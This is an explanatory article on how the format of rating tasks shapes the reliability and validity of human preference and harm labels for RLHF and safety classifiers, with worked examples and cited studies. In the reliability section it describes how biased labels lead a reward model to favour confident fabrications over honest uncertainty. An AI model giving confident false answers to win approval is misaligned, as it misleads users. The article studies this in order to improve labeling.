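# How the Format of Rating Tasks Affects the Reliability of Human Preference and Harm Labels

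## What raters are asked to do, and what makes a label good

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, and it learns to reproduce the patterns in that writing, including harmful ones. They then train it further to make it an assistant. Much of this further training relies on raters, also called annotators, labelers or evaluators, who read the model's replies and record judgments of them, called labels.

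A preference label records a rater's judgment that one reply is better than another, and sometimes how much better. A harm label records a rater's judgment of whether a prompt (the user's message) or a reply is harmful, or how harmful it is. Developers use the two kinds of label somewhat differently when building the system.

### How labels enter a language model

Preference labels usually enter a model's training through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to build InstructGPT, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the method in the same three stages. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to prompts, and it trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked between four and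 nine replies to the same prompt. Each pair of replies in a ranking counts as one preference label, so a ranking of four gives six labels and a ranking of nine gives 36.

OpenAI used these pairs to train a second model, called a reward model, that takes a prompt and a reply and returns a number. Training adjusted the reward model until the replies that raters preferred tended to get higher numbers. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference between two replies' numbers into the probability that a rater prefers one to the other. The language model then generated replies to prompts, the reward model scored them, and a learning algorithm made high-scoring replies more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the model trained to imitate the contractors.

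That last stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The reward model took the raters' place, so any habit in their judgments, good or bad, also shaped replies that no rater had judged. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) includes another step between the ranking and the reward model, which is combining the answers when several raters judged the same replies. Some related methods, such as direct preference optimization, depend just as much on the preference labels but train the language model on them directly, without a reward model.

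Lambert explains in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that developers use human preferences when there is no right answer to check against. A program can check a piece of code or a sum, but it can't determine which of two poems is better. As more training moves to checkable tasks, human preferences may become somewhat less important. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) consider this possibility in *Position* and judge, without measuring it, that preferences remain central to safety training, personalization and evaluation.

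Developers often use harm labels to build a safety classifier, a model that sorts prompts or replies into harmful and safe so that the harmful ones can be blocked or used to test another model. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), raters saw only the prompt and placed it on a four-point scale: completely safe, uncertain safe, uncertain harmful, completely harmful. The researchers set no threshold for the two uncertain grades and reduced the scale to safe or harmful before training and testing their classifier.

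A prompt's harm label doesn't reliably show whether the reply is safe. In the 41,944 prompt–reply pairs of *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), at least 93% of the replies to prompts labeled "malicious" were safe. A single language model, not a group of people, supplied those labels, so the exact figure depends on its judgment. The gap is wide enough that anyone collecting labels has to decide early whether raters should judge the prompt or the reply.

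Harm labels can also be used in RLHF. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, trained DeepMind's question-answering assistant Sparrow with two types of reward model. One type learned from raters' choices of the best of several replies. The other learned from conversations in which raters tried to make the assistant break a particular rule and then recorded whether it had. When the researchers trained the assistant on preferences alone, raters chose its replies far more often, but it also broke more rules.

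Preferences may carry so little information about harm partly because harmful replies are rare in ordinary data. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers score replies for overall quality and another mark specific faults. Harmful replies made up less than 1% of the sample, and harmfulness had no measurable weight in the overall scores.

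### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently an item gets the same label from different raters or at different times. Validity is how well the label captures what the collector wants to measure. Both terms come from the social sciences. Jacobs and Wallach, in *Measurement and Fairness* (2019), adapted them for computing, where people also try to measure qualities that can't be observed directly, such as helpfulness and harmfulness.

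An invented example shows how labels can be reliable and still wrong. A user asks when the footbridge in a small town opened. One reply confidently gives a false date, 1911. The other is "I don't know, but you could try the town archive." Five raters who have never heard of the bridge compare the replies, and all choose the first. Two weeks later they compare the same pair again and make the same choice. The labels are perfectly reliable, both between raters and over time. But if the collector wanted to know which reply serves the user better, all five labels are wrong, and a reward model trained on many such pairs will give high scores to confident fabrications.

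There is evidence that a reply's tone affects how many factual errors raters report. Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models answer either authoritatively or cautiously, had crowdworkers mark the factual errors, and then checked a subset of 300 examples themselves. The crowdworkers missed errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive replies. They reported more errors in cautious replies than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. The researchers admit that their own checks are imperfect too, but that reversal is hard to explain without an effect of tone.

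The raters in that experiment overlooked falsehoods, but people may also prefer a falsehood they know about. Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024), in *Fool Me, Fool Me*, told 71 participants that one of two replies contained false information and that in the other the model acknowledged it might not know. Participants chose the false reply in 247 of 355 comparisons (69.6%). The share was 68% in a second group, whose members had to judge, after choosing, whether a sentence in their chosen reply was true. Each participant made five choices, so the comparisons are not independent and the effective sample is smaller than the number of comparisons. Participants said afterwards that accuracy mattered more to them than confidence.

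Whether these labels are "wrong" depends on their purpose. They may be valid as a record of what people pick on the spot, but not as a record of which reply is more truthful. The fix depends on why the rater chose the less truthful reply. A rater who missed the error needs to look things up, and one who saw it and didn't mind needs an instruction about what to prefer. The guidelines in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which describes one of NVIDIA's public preference datasets, cover both cases. Raters should search the internet when unsure, and should prefer the reply that expresses uncertainty when a question has no definite answer.

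High agreement therefore doesn't show that labels are valid, so a collector needs other checks. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) lists several that Jacobs and Wallach proposed. For harm labels, a collector would check whether the question covers every relevant kind of harm, whether the labels correlate with another measurement of harm, and whether they predict anything observable, such as later complaints. In the position paper *Beyond Agreement*, Thomas and Borchers (2025) argue that labels of tutoring should be judged by whether models trained on them improve students' learning, and that the field's reliance on rater agreement has held this back. Agreement is still useful, because labels that change from rater to rater for no reason can't be valid measurements.

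Chance-corrected agreement measures how much raters agree beyond what chance would produce, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Papers report it under names such as Krippendorff's alpha or Cohen's kappa. The correction matters most when one answer is rare. Two raters who each mark at random one reply in ten as harmful will agree on 82% of replies (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports four studies in which fewer than 14% of the labels were positive and raters agreed on more than 85% of texts, yet alpha was below 0.45.

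### Why raters disagree

Some disagreement is random error. A rater misreads a sentence, presses the wrong button or loses concentration, and would have answered differently on another day. In one dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, a rater gave the same useless reply a score of 47 once and 1 another time. The reply just repeated the prompt word for word. Errors like this cancel out with more raters. If each rater is right 80% of the time and they err independently, the majority of three is right 90% of the time and the majority of five is right 94% of the time.

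Systematic error pushes many raters in the same direction, as a reply's confident tone can. Adding raters can then make the majority label wrong more often. If each rater has a 70% chance of choosing the false reply about the footbridge, a majority of three will choose it 78% of the time, and a majority of five 84%. Labels can therefore become more consistent while being wrong, which is why *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* links random error to reliability and systematic error to validity.

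Raters sometimes disagree because they hold different views, not because any of them made an error. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports this among mental-health experts, whose professional frameworks led them to judge AI replies differently. They disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm. On one factor, boundaries, the intraclass correlation was 0.087. This statistic is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the replies, so more than nine tenths came from the raters and from error. Averaging doesn't resolve this kind of disagreement. If one expert gives a reply 1 out of 5 and another gives it 5, the average of 3 reflects neither expert's view. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* points out that standard RLHF nevertheless treats disagreement as noise around one stable preference.

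In practice the three are hard to tell apart. Raters may take "helpful" to mean informative, emotionally supportive or easy to act on, and their labels will then differ as if they held different opinions, when the cause is an ambiguous question. Sometimes raters have no opinion to record. Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater who scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale, and it is hard to see what settled preference anyone could have about a greeting.

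Inconsistent raters can also skew labels in one direction. In a second dataset, where people graded the harm of prompts, the less consistent half of the raters gave grades about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers say it is an open question whether the remaining labels would train a better reward model.

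Showing raters the same item twice helps somewhat to separate slips from settled opinions, because raters tend to change a label they gave by mistake and repeat one that reflects their view. They also repeat labels that come from a shared bias. Since every rater has that bias, only an outside check, such as an expert's answer or the facts, will expose it.

### One pair of replies, three labels

Suppose a user asks a model what happens when household cleaning products are mixed. In reply A, the model refuses to discuss it. In reply B, it names the dangerous combinations, such as bleach with ammonia or acidic cleaners, explains that they give off toxic gas, and warns the user never to mix them.

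If the question is "which is better?", most raters will probably choose B, and the label will be "B is better than A". B answers the user and may prevent an accident. Refusals also tend to fare badly in overall judgments. Of the faults that Hosking and colleagues tracked, refusing a reasonable request lowered quality scores the most.

If raters are asked "is this harmful?" about each reply separately, they will probably mark both safe, and the labels won't distinguish the replies. Some raters will hesitate over B, because a malicious reader could use the same facts. OpenAI had this difficulty with InstructGPT. It first asked raters whether a reply was "potentially harmful", but Ouyang and colleagues dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether a reply contained violent content or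 denigrated a protected group.

Suppose the developer has a list of rules, and rule 4 forbids the assistant from naming combinations of household products that produce toxic gas. A careful rater who is asked "Does this break rule 4?" must answer yes for B and no for A, even if they think B is a far better reply. Although none of these raters made a mistake, training on the first label would push the language model toward B, training on the harm labels would not push it either way, and training on the rule label would push it toward A.

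A few words in a rule can reverse the outcome. Sparrow's rule against financial advice had an exception in brackets for general questions about investment. If rule 4 had a similar exception for warnings, B would pass.

Specific questions seem to give steadier answers. Glaese and colleagues had two raters judge the same dialogues against specific harm rules and against one general rule on harmful statements. Alpha was 0.53 for whether any specific rule was broken and 0.37 for the general rule. These figures measure only reliability. If rule 4 is a bad rule, raters can apply it with perfect consistency and still teach the model to withhold a useful warning.

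The wording also determines whose judgment the label records. Coyne distinguishes raters who extend the designers' judgment, raters who supply evidence about a fact or about what a community believes, and raters who have authority to decide as representatives of the public. For reply B, the corresponding questions might be "does this fit company policy?", "would most people find this harmful?" and "should the assistant be allowed to say this?" A rater could reasonably answer yes to one and no to the others. Many real instructions don't specify which role raters have, and Coyne suspects that this explains some of the low agreement in the literature.

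### The decisions, in order

Lambert describes a typical contract for human data, worth about $500,000, in which the buyer throws out much of the first batches while the goals and methods are still narrowing. Someone who wants to waste less than that has to settle the following, roughly in this order:

1. What the label is for, and whose judgment it should contain. OpenAI's raters put helpfulness first when they labelled training data for InstructGPT, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they evaluated the finished model, so the same reply could earn different labels from the same team.
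2. What the rater looks at: a prompt, one reply, or two replies to the same prompt. With two replies the rater makes a side-by-side comparison; with one, a single-response rating.
3. The rubric, meaning the written criteria that tell raters what to look for and how to turn it into a label. Rule 4 and its possible exception belong here.
4. The screen and the order of questions. Raters may favour a reply because of where it appears, which is a position effect.
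5. Who rates, and with what training. A collector may want toxicologists for the cleaning-products question, or ordinary users, and may hold a calibration round in which raters label the same items and discuss their differences.
6. How much time raters get and how many items they face in a sitting. Looking up whether two chemicals react takes longer than noticing a refusal.
7. How many raters see each item, and how to check them. Besides agreement, collectors use gold items, whose labels experts have fixed in advance. Coyne warns that neither check suits labels that should reflect a divided public.
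8. How often each rater errs, and what the true label probably is, where there is a true label.
9. How to combine the answers: by majority, by sending hard cases to adjudication (a discussion or a further, usually senior, rater), or by keeping the split. If three raters call reply B safe and two call it harmful, "safe" and "60% safe" are different things to train on. A collector who stored every individual label can still change this decision after the raters have gone home.

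## Choosing between comparing two replies and rating one

Once a collector has decided what the labels are for, the next choice is the form of the question. Take again the two replies about household cleaning products, where A refuses and B names the dangerous mixtures. A rater could judge them in any of five formats:

- Binary choice. The rater picks A or B and has no other option.
- Choice with ties. The rater may also answer "about equal".
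- Graded preference. The rater also records how much better the preferred reply is. The scale in *HelpSteer2-Preference* has three grades on each side (slightly better, better, much better) and no tie in the middle.
- Numeric rating. The rater looks at one reply and gives it a number, such as 1 to 5 for helpfulness. A yes/no harm label is the same format with only two values.
- Error marking. The rater highlights each fault and records its type and severity, and a formula turns the marks into a score. People who evaluate translations call their standard version Multidimensional Quality Metrics. One major error and one minor error cost a translation six points, and three minor errors cost three.

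Binary choices, choices with ties and graded preferences all compare two responses side by side, while a numeric rating scores a single response. Annotators can mark errors in one text or in two shown together.

### Thurstone's idea

In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone set out comparative judgment, a method in which people see two items and say which has more of some quality. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) write in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* that its central assumption is that people are more reliable when they compare two items than when they evaluate each alone.

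The reasoning is that a score depends on a standard, and every rater has a different one. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 experts on Chinese painting scored pictures from 1 to 5. Their individual averages ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One expert gave a 1 or a 5 10% of the time, and another did so 81% of the time. The experts worked in three panels that saw different pictures, but the pictures alone can hardly explain a range that wide.

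Suppose a strict rater gives reply A a 2 and reply B a 3, while a lenient rater gives them a 4 and a 5. Their scores differ, but both think B is better, and a comparison would have shown that. A simpler fix is to subtract each rater's average from their scores, which makes the two raters agree perfectly. If comparison has a real advantage, it must come from solving problems that subtraction can't, such as standards that shift during the session or a scale with too few steps to separate two similar replies.

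Shifts in a rater's standards are a particular worry when labeling harm. After reading several very offensive comments, a rater may stop noticing moderately offensive ones. Hada, Sudhir and colleagues (2021), in *Ruddit*, argue that comparison largely avoids this, since a numbed rater can still tell which of two comments is worse. That is plausible, but they didn't test it against ratings.

### From choices to scores: the Bradley–Terry formula

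A pile of choices is not yet a score for each reply. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry formula from the previous section, which its two authors published in 1952. For replies A and B with scores a and b, it reads:

P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

Turned round, it gives the gap in scores that corresponds to a win rate p:

a − b = ln(p / (1 − p))

If raters prefer A to B in 75% of comparisons, the odds are three to one and the gap between the replies is ln 3, about 1.10. A win rate of 50% means no gap, and 90% means a gap of ln 9, about 2.20. Gaps add up, so if A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, A should beat C 90% of the time, even if no rater compared A with C. A collector can therefore rank many replies from a fraction of the possible pairs. This assumes that all the replies lie on a single line from worse to better. Raters who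 prefer A to B for its accuracy and B to C for its warmth may not prefer A to C at the predicted rate.

Training a reward model with this formula uses a penalty for each comparison, equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. The penalty is 0.29 if the model scores the chosen reply 1.10 higher than the rejected one, and 1.39 if it scores the rejected reply 1.10 higher. Training changes the model more in the second case.

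The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two replies' scores. Adding 100 to every score leaves each prediction unchanged, so the scores have no natural zero and no point at which a reply becomes good enough or safe enough.

### Ties and degrees of preference

The basic formula has no place for a tie. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, dropped every "equal" pair before they trained a reward model on comparisons, because this kind of training can't learn from one. Zhao and colleagues kept theirs by using an extension called the Davidson model, which adds a third term for ties to the bottom of the fraction:

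P(tie) = ν·exp((a + b)/2) / (exp(a) + exp(b) + ν·exp((a + b)/2))

The constant ν reflects how readily raters call two items equal. With ν = 1 and the same gap of 1.10, A wins 52% of comparisons, B wins 17% and 30% are ties. Excluding ties, A still wins three in four comparisons.

Researchers disagree about whether to let raters call a tie. *HelpSteer2-Preference* left the option out to stop raters from avoiding a choice and to make them look harder at small differences. The painting experiment gives some support to the concern about avoidance. One expert never called a tie, another did so for 25.7% of pairs, and experts who called more ties tended to agree less with the panel. But a rater who sees no difference and has to choose will pick more or less at random, and the label will look like any other preference.

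A graded scale softens this, because raters with a weak preference can say so. Developers then have to decide how to use the grade. One method subtracts it from the score gap before computing the penalty, so a "much better" reply has to score much higher than the other. Another multiplies the penalty by 1, 2 or 3, depending on the grade, which is roughly like showing the model a "much better" pair three times.

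NVIDIA's team tried both on *HelpSteer2-Preference*, where the same raters had also scored each reply's helpfulness. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model should score the better of two replies higher. A model trained only on which reply raters preferred got 91.5%. Adding the margin left the score at 91.5%, while the multiplied penalty raised it to 92.7%. A model trained only on the helpfulness ratings got 93.0%. The gap between ratings and plain preferences was wider on the safety tasks, at 94.6% to 90.5%. The highest overall score, 93.7%, came from training on ratings first and then on graded preferences with the multiplied penalty.

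These differences are small and come from one benchmark. Still, they are awkward for anyone who thinks that comparisons are simply the better data.

### Do raters agree more when they compare?

The fairest test gives the same people the same items in each format. Song and colleagues came close to this with translators who mark errors professionally. Eight judged Chinese-to-English translations and ten judged English-to-German ones, with ten translations of each passage. Three of them judged each translation, and the same three judged it in every format: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two side by side, and ranking two side by side without marking errors. The ranking used a five-point scale, from "much better" for one translation, through "about the same", to "much better" for the other.

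| | Error marking, one at a time | Error marking, side by side | Ranking only, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha, Chinese–English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, English–German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |
| Ties, Chinese–English | 7.4% | 16.6% | 18.6% |
| Ties, English–German | 6.9% | 11.5% | 16.2% |
| Time per translation | baseline | about 20% more | about 60% less |

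Agreement rose in both side-by-side formats, but only very slightly for plain ranking. Song and colleagues say the side-by-side formats didn't significantly increase agreement among these experts. They suspect that ranking requires translators to weigh accuracy, style and everything else at once, and that each translator does this differently. The Chinese–English figures also exclude one translator who marked far more errors than the others, which removes 157 of the 377 segments.

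Showing the translations side by side more clearly improved how consistently translators marked them. When the same mistake appeared in both translations, translators working on one at a time marked the same words in both 27% of the time for Chinese–English and 45% for English–German. When they saw the two side by side, they did so 68% and 79% of the time. Consistency also improved, to a lesser extent, between translations that a translator had never seen together. In the Chinese–English set, translators also marked more major accuracy errors when they saw the translations side by side, 3,027 compared with 2,120. They had previously put some of the additional errors in other categories, but when the researchers checked 50 passages, they found many that had not been marked at all.

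An extra year of practice may explain part of this, since the translators marked single translations in 2023 and did the side-by-side work in 2024. The 60% time saving is also relative to error marking, which is slow, so it doesn't show that comparing two texts is faster than giving one of them a quick score out of 5.

Zhao and colleagues make the strongest case for comparison. Their experts judged 150 paintings on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. They first scored each painting from 1 to 5, with reference paintings for each level that should have helped them score consistently. After two days' rest, they chose between pairs, with ties allowed. The researchers then turned each expert's judgments into rankings, and the experts agreed more with one another when the rankings came from comparisons. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical and near 0 when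 they are unrelated, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Because W uses only the order in which each expert ranked the paintings, the difference can't be due to some experts scoring more leniently than others.

In a stricter test, the researchers used only the pairs that the experts had compared, and inferred a preference from the ratings by checking which painting had scored higher. Alpha was 0.373 for the direct comparisons and 0.309 for the ratings. All five experts agreed on 42.4% of pairs when they compared the paintings directly, and on 28.7% when the researchers inferred the choice from scores. However, the experts had already studied every painting once before they made the comparisons.

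They had also spent far longer on the comparisons, about 108 hours in total against 7 for the ratings, or 7.2 hours per expert against 28 minutes. One expert's comparisons gave a ranking that correlated 0.86 with the whole panel's comparisons, while the average ratings of three experts correlated 0.91 with the whole panel's ratings. These correlations are only roughly comparable because their reference points differ, but the three experts' ratings would take a combined total of about a fifth of the time one expert needed for comparisons. Zhao and colleagues chose a dense design, with each painting in about 24 pairs, and a design with fewer pairs would have taken less time. Even so, on a fixed budget, paying for extra raters may be more useful than paying for comparisons.

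Crowdworkers showed a larger effect. Stureborg, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions*, had language models answer worries about vaccines by drawing on an opinion the reader already held. They randomly assigned workers either to score how well each answer did this, from 1 to 5, or to choose between two answers. Workers who compared answers agreed on 57.3% of labels, while those who scored them agreed on 44.2%. Because assignment was random, practice and familiarity can't explain the difference, as they could in the translation and painting experiments.

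The researchers attribute part of the gap to ties. Scoring produced ties in 19.5% of pairs, and direct comparison in 8.5%. Ties lower raw agreement because a pair with close scores can come out as a tie for one worker and a win for another, and because spreading answers over three outcomes lowers the agreement expected by chance. If the non-tied answers split evenly between the two replies, workers guessing at these rates would agree on about 36% of the scored pairs and 43% of the compared ones. After correcting for chance, agreement is roughly 0.13 for scores and 0.26 for comparisons, so comparison still does better, though both figures are low.

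Rating items one at a time also doesn't always produce more ties. In the translation experiment it produced the fewest, because error points add up to many possible totals. A scale with more steps produces fewer ties, but some of the new differences will be noise, like the erratic 100-point scores in the previous section.

*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also reports that comparison is faster and more consistent, but the evidence is weak. Eight people answered ten questions per format. They took 10.2 seconds to rate a caption and about 9.5 to compare two, and most of the pairs that mixed different images had an obvious winner. The researchers also measured agreement differently for each format.

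### When the two formats give different answers

If ratings and comparisons measured the same thing, the reply with the higher rating would usually win the comparison. Bansal and colleagues checked this on replies from a small language model, Alpaca-7B. People rated single replies from 1 to 7 and separately compared pairs with a tie allowed. The researchers then worked out which reply in each pair had the higher rating. Their table for 500 pairs gives these shares:

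| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: reply 1 better | Comparison: reply 2 better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Ratings: reply 1 higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Ratings: reply 2 higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The diagonal cells, where the two formats agree, add up to 40.6%, so the formats disagree on 59.4% of pairs. (The paper's text gives 58% for humans, but its tables show that figure for GPT-3.5-Turbo, which labeled a much larger set.) In most of the disagreements, which make up 45.0% of all pairs, one format gave a tie and the other a winner. The formats gave opposite winners in only 14.2% of pairs.

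"Nearly 60% disagreement" thus sounds worse than it is, though the disagreement is not trivial. Both formats named a winner in 41.5% of pairs, and in about a third of those, or 14.2% of all pairs, they named different winners.

Some of this disagreement is probably ordinary noise. The paper also reports 62.7% agreement between one person's comparison and the majority of three others, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. Scored the same way, agreement between ratings and comparisons was 63.1%. Switching formats seems to have changed the labels about as much as switching raters within one format. Separating the effect of format from noise would require giving raters the same items twice in the same format and checking how often they contradict themselves.

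Bansal and colleagues think that noise doesn't fully explain the disagreement between formats, and that people attend to different qualities in each. In one of their examples, raters who compared two replies liked the second for its density and found the first dull. Raters who scored the replies singly marked the second down for the same density and for not following the instructions. The abstract describes the opposite tendency, with dense replies doing better in ratings and accurate ones in comparisons, so the examples don't settle which quality each format favors. The pairs on which the formats disagreed were closer in perceived quality than the rest, so the choice of format will probably matter more as models improve and their replies become harder to tell apart.

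The format also affected which reward model did better. The researchers trained one reward model on ratings from GPT-3.5-Turbo and another on its comparisons, then had each pick the best of 64 Alpaca replies to a prompt. People judged the picks against replies from an older OpenAI model. When they compared replies, Alpaca's own replies won 33.9% of the time, the ratings-trained model's picks 39.2%, and the comparison-trained model's picks 45.1%. When they rated replies instead, the ratings-trained model led, gaining 5.0 points over plain Alpaca, while the comparison-trained model gained 4.3.

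Bansal and colleagues conclude that evaluation favors whichever model was trained on feedback in the same format. The evidence is weaker for ratings, where a lead of 0.7 points on 553 prompts is about four prompts and could easily be luck. A safer conclusion is that only the people who compared replies saw a winner. That is still a problem for anyone who reports a win rate, since the same two models can look clearly different or about equal depending on whether people compare replies or rate them.

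Comparison may also pick up differences that ratings miss. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, raters first scored two replies from 1 to 5 and then said which they preferred. They consistently preferred one reply in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores. A 5-point scale is coarse, so two replies can both deserve a 3 without being equally good.

The 45.5% figure is probably too high because of how the researchers combined the answers. Three to five raters judged each pair, with no tie allowed, and the researchers averaged the three most similar answers. Suppose raters see no difference and pick one of the two "slightly better" options at random. With three raters, all three will match in 25% of pairs, and with four, at least three will match in 62.5%. With five, at least three always match, so every pair would appear to show a consistent preference. Some of the 45.5% must be real, since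 preferences followed score differences closely elsewhere in the data (a correlation of 0.90), but guessing and a slight lean toward the second reply could have produced a good part of it.

### Harm needs a line, and a comparison doesn't draw one

Nearly all of this evidence concerns quality. The raters judged translations, paintings, captions and the helpfulness of replies, and even the vaccine workers judged how well an answer suited its reader, not whether it could hurt anyone. Comparing replies for harm has a further problem, because the label doesn't record whether either reply is acceptable. Suppose a user asks for help threatening a former partner, and one reply offers a vague threat while the other offers a detailed one. A rater who compares them will choose the vague threat as less harmful, and a reward model will learn to score it higher, even though both replies should have failed.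 The gap between their scores might equal the gap between two harmless replies, one of which is slightly rude.

A comparison task can let raters decline to pick a winner. *HelpSteer2-Preference* includes the option "Neither response is valid" for cases where both replies are so bad that choosing between them is pointless. The researchers excluded those ratings from their dataset, which makes sense for helpfulness, but someone collecting harm labels would want to keep them.

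Random comparisons are also wasteful because so few replies are harmful. If one reply in a hundred is harmful, 98% of random pairs contain no harmful reply, and the collector learns nothing about harm from the rater's choices in those pairs.

Few studies seem to have directly tested how format affects harm labels, and the existing ones concern social media posts. Several use best–worst scaling, in which a rater sees four items and picks the most and the least harmful. If the rater picks A as the most harmful of A, B, C and D, and D as the least, those two choices settle five of the six possible pairs, all except B and C. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, found that three best–worst judgments per term gave scores as reliable as ten ratings per term, but they measured how positive or negative the terms were, not how harmful.

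Poletto, Basile and colleagues (2019), in *Annotating Hate Speech*, ran the most direct test. Crowdworkers labeled the same 4,000 Italian tweets about immigrants, Muslims and Roma in three formats: yes or no, a five-step scale from positive to incitement, and best–worst scaling. With yes/no labels, about 16% of the tweets counted as hate speech. The five-step scale captured distinctions that the yes/no labels missed, with workers rating only 27% of tweets as neutral or positive, half as negative but polite, 20% as abusive, and under 3% as openly inciting hatred or violence.

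The experiment can't show which format gives more reliable harm labels, because the researchers measured agreement within each format and warn that the figures aren't comparable. They also trained a simple classifier on each set of labels. Best–worst labels gave the highest overall score, 0.644 on a scale where 1 is perfect, against 0.627 for yes/no and 0.594 at best for the rating scale. But the researchers had to convert the best–worst scores to yes/no labels for training, and the result depended on the cut-off. The most permissive cut-off labelled over 40% of the tweets hateful, and the strictest about 4%. The classifier did best with the permissive one, which gave it the most hateful examples to learn from, and at the two stricter cut-offs it did worse than with plain yes/no labels. The classifier scores are therefore weak evidence of whether the labels were right. The differences in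 time and money were clearer. The rating scale took twice as long as yes/no for about the same pay, and best–worst scaling took the most time and money.

Hada and colleagues used best–worst scaling on 6,000 Reddit comments and showed that comparison can rank offensiveness consistently. When they randomly split the answers into two halves and scored every comment from each half, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.88. This took up to 48 judgments per comment and deliberate sampling. Two thirds of the comments came from those with the most negative or most agitated wording, which reduced the problem of comparing harmless comments with each other. Because the study used only best–worst scaling, it can't show whether comparison is more reliable than rating.

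One weakness of yes/no questions is that each rater draws the line in a different place. In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, internet users judged whether messages were hate speech and whether they should be banned, and also rated how offensive they were. Reliability was very low, and the researchers suggest that hate speech perhaps shouldn't be a yes-or-no decision. But a filter must either block a message or let it through, so if raters give scores instead, the developer has to choose a cutoff afterwards, as Poletto and colleagues did. That cutoff is at least the same for all raters, and the developer can change it without paying for new labels.

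Zhao and colleagues offer a practical way to connect comparisons to such a line. They chose a few paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on, at each of several rating levels, and used them as fixed points when turning comparisons into scores. These anchors reduced the average difference between two methods of computing the scores from 0.28 to 0.16 points on the 5-point scale. Someone collecting harm labels could do the same with replies that experts have already placed just above and just below the line. This is a reasonable idea, but the evidence for it comes from ratings of paintings.

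### Which format for which purpose

For preference labels that will train a reward model on quality, a sensible default is to have raters compare two replies side by side and grade how strongly they prefer one. Raters agree with each other at least as much as when they rate replies individually, and the grades record the strength of a preference, which a simple choice does not. Asking the same raters to rate each reply is also worthwhile, since they have already read both and the combination did best in NVIDIA's test. Converting old ratings into preferences is a poor substitute because so many pairs are tied.

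A comparison with a tie option is a quick and usually sufficient way to find out which of two models people prefer. If the result will decide a release, a second group should rate each reply on its own. If one model leads in the comparison but not in the ratings, its lead may be real but is probably small. A developer who needs to know what is wrong with the replies should have raters mark errors in two replies shown together, so that they treat the same fault alike in both. Tracking one model over months, or holding it to a fixed standard, requires raters to score single replies against reference examples that stay the same.

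Harm labels for a filter should come from single-response ratings, because the filter needs a label for each item. A short scale with a description for every step keeps more information than yes/no, though Poletto's crowdworkers took twice as long with their scale as with yes/no. Comparisons are best used for borderline cases. *Online hate ratings vary by extremes* (2019) reports that, across 5,665 ratings, raters agreed least on moderately hateful comments, and suggests that clear cases need fewer labels. When harm and quality both matter for the same pair, the rater should judge separately which reply is better and whether each is acceptable. The quality of the second judgment depends on how well "acceptable" is defined.

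## Writing the criteria for harm and quality

Two raters can agree on every fact about a reply and still label it differently if one thinks "harmful" covers warnings about dangerous chemicals and the other doesn't. A rubric settles such questions before the raters start. Writing one involves several choices, and nearly all of them apply to the question about household cleaning products.

### A vague rubric and a precise one

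Suppose a collector wants harm labels for replies to questions about mixing cleaning products. A vague rubric might be two sentences long:

> Mark the reply harmful if it contains dangerous information about chemicals. Otherwise mark it safe.

A precise version might read:

In this example of harm criteria, raters judge only the reply. They use the user's message to understand it, but don't mark a reply harmful because the user meant harm. They also ignore whether the reply is useful, which a separate question covers. Raters first decide whether the reply helps someone produce toxic gas on purpose. They answer yes if it gives amounts, steps or ways to make the effect stronger, and no if it only names products that people must not mix, describes symptoms or explains what to do after an accident. For example, "Never mix bleach with ammonia, because the fumes damage your lungs" is a no, but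 the same sentence followed by amounts and steps is a yes. Raters then decide whether the reply presents a dangerous mixture as safe. If they answered yes to either question, they choose level 1 if a reader would need more information before anyone could get hurt, or level 2 if someone could get hurt by following the reply as written.

Both versions are invented, but the disagreements in this table are ones that a collector could expect.

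| What the reply does | Why raters may split under the vague rubric | Label under the precise rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to discuss the subject | Some will count leaving the user uninformed as harm | No to A and B |
| Names the dangerous mixtures and warns against them | The information is dangerous, but the reply protects the user | No to A and B |
| Refuses a user who wants to poison a neighbor | The conversation is alarming and the reply isn't | No to A and B |
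| Gives a warning, then amounts and steps | The warning reassures some raters | Yes to A, level 2 |
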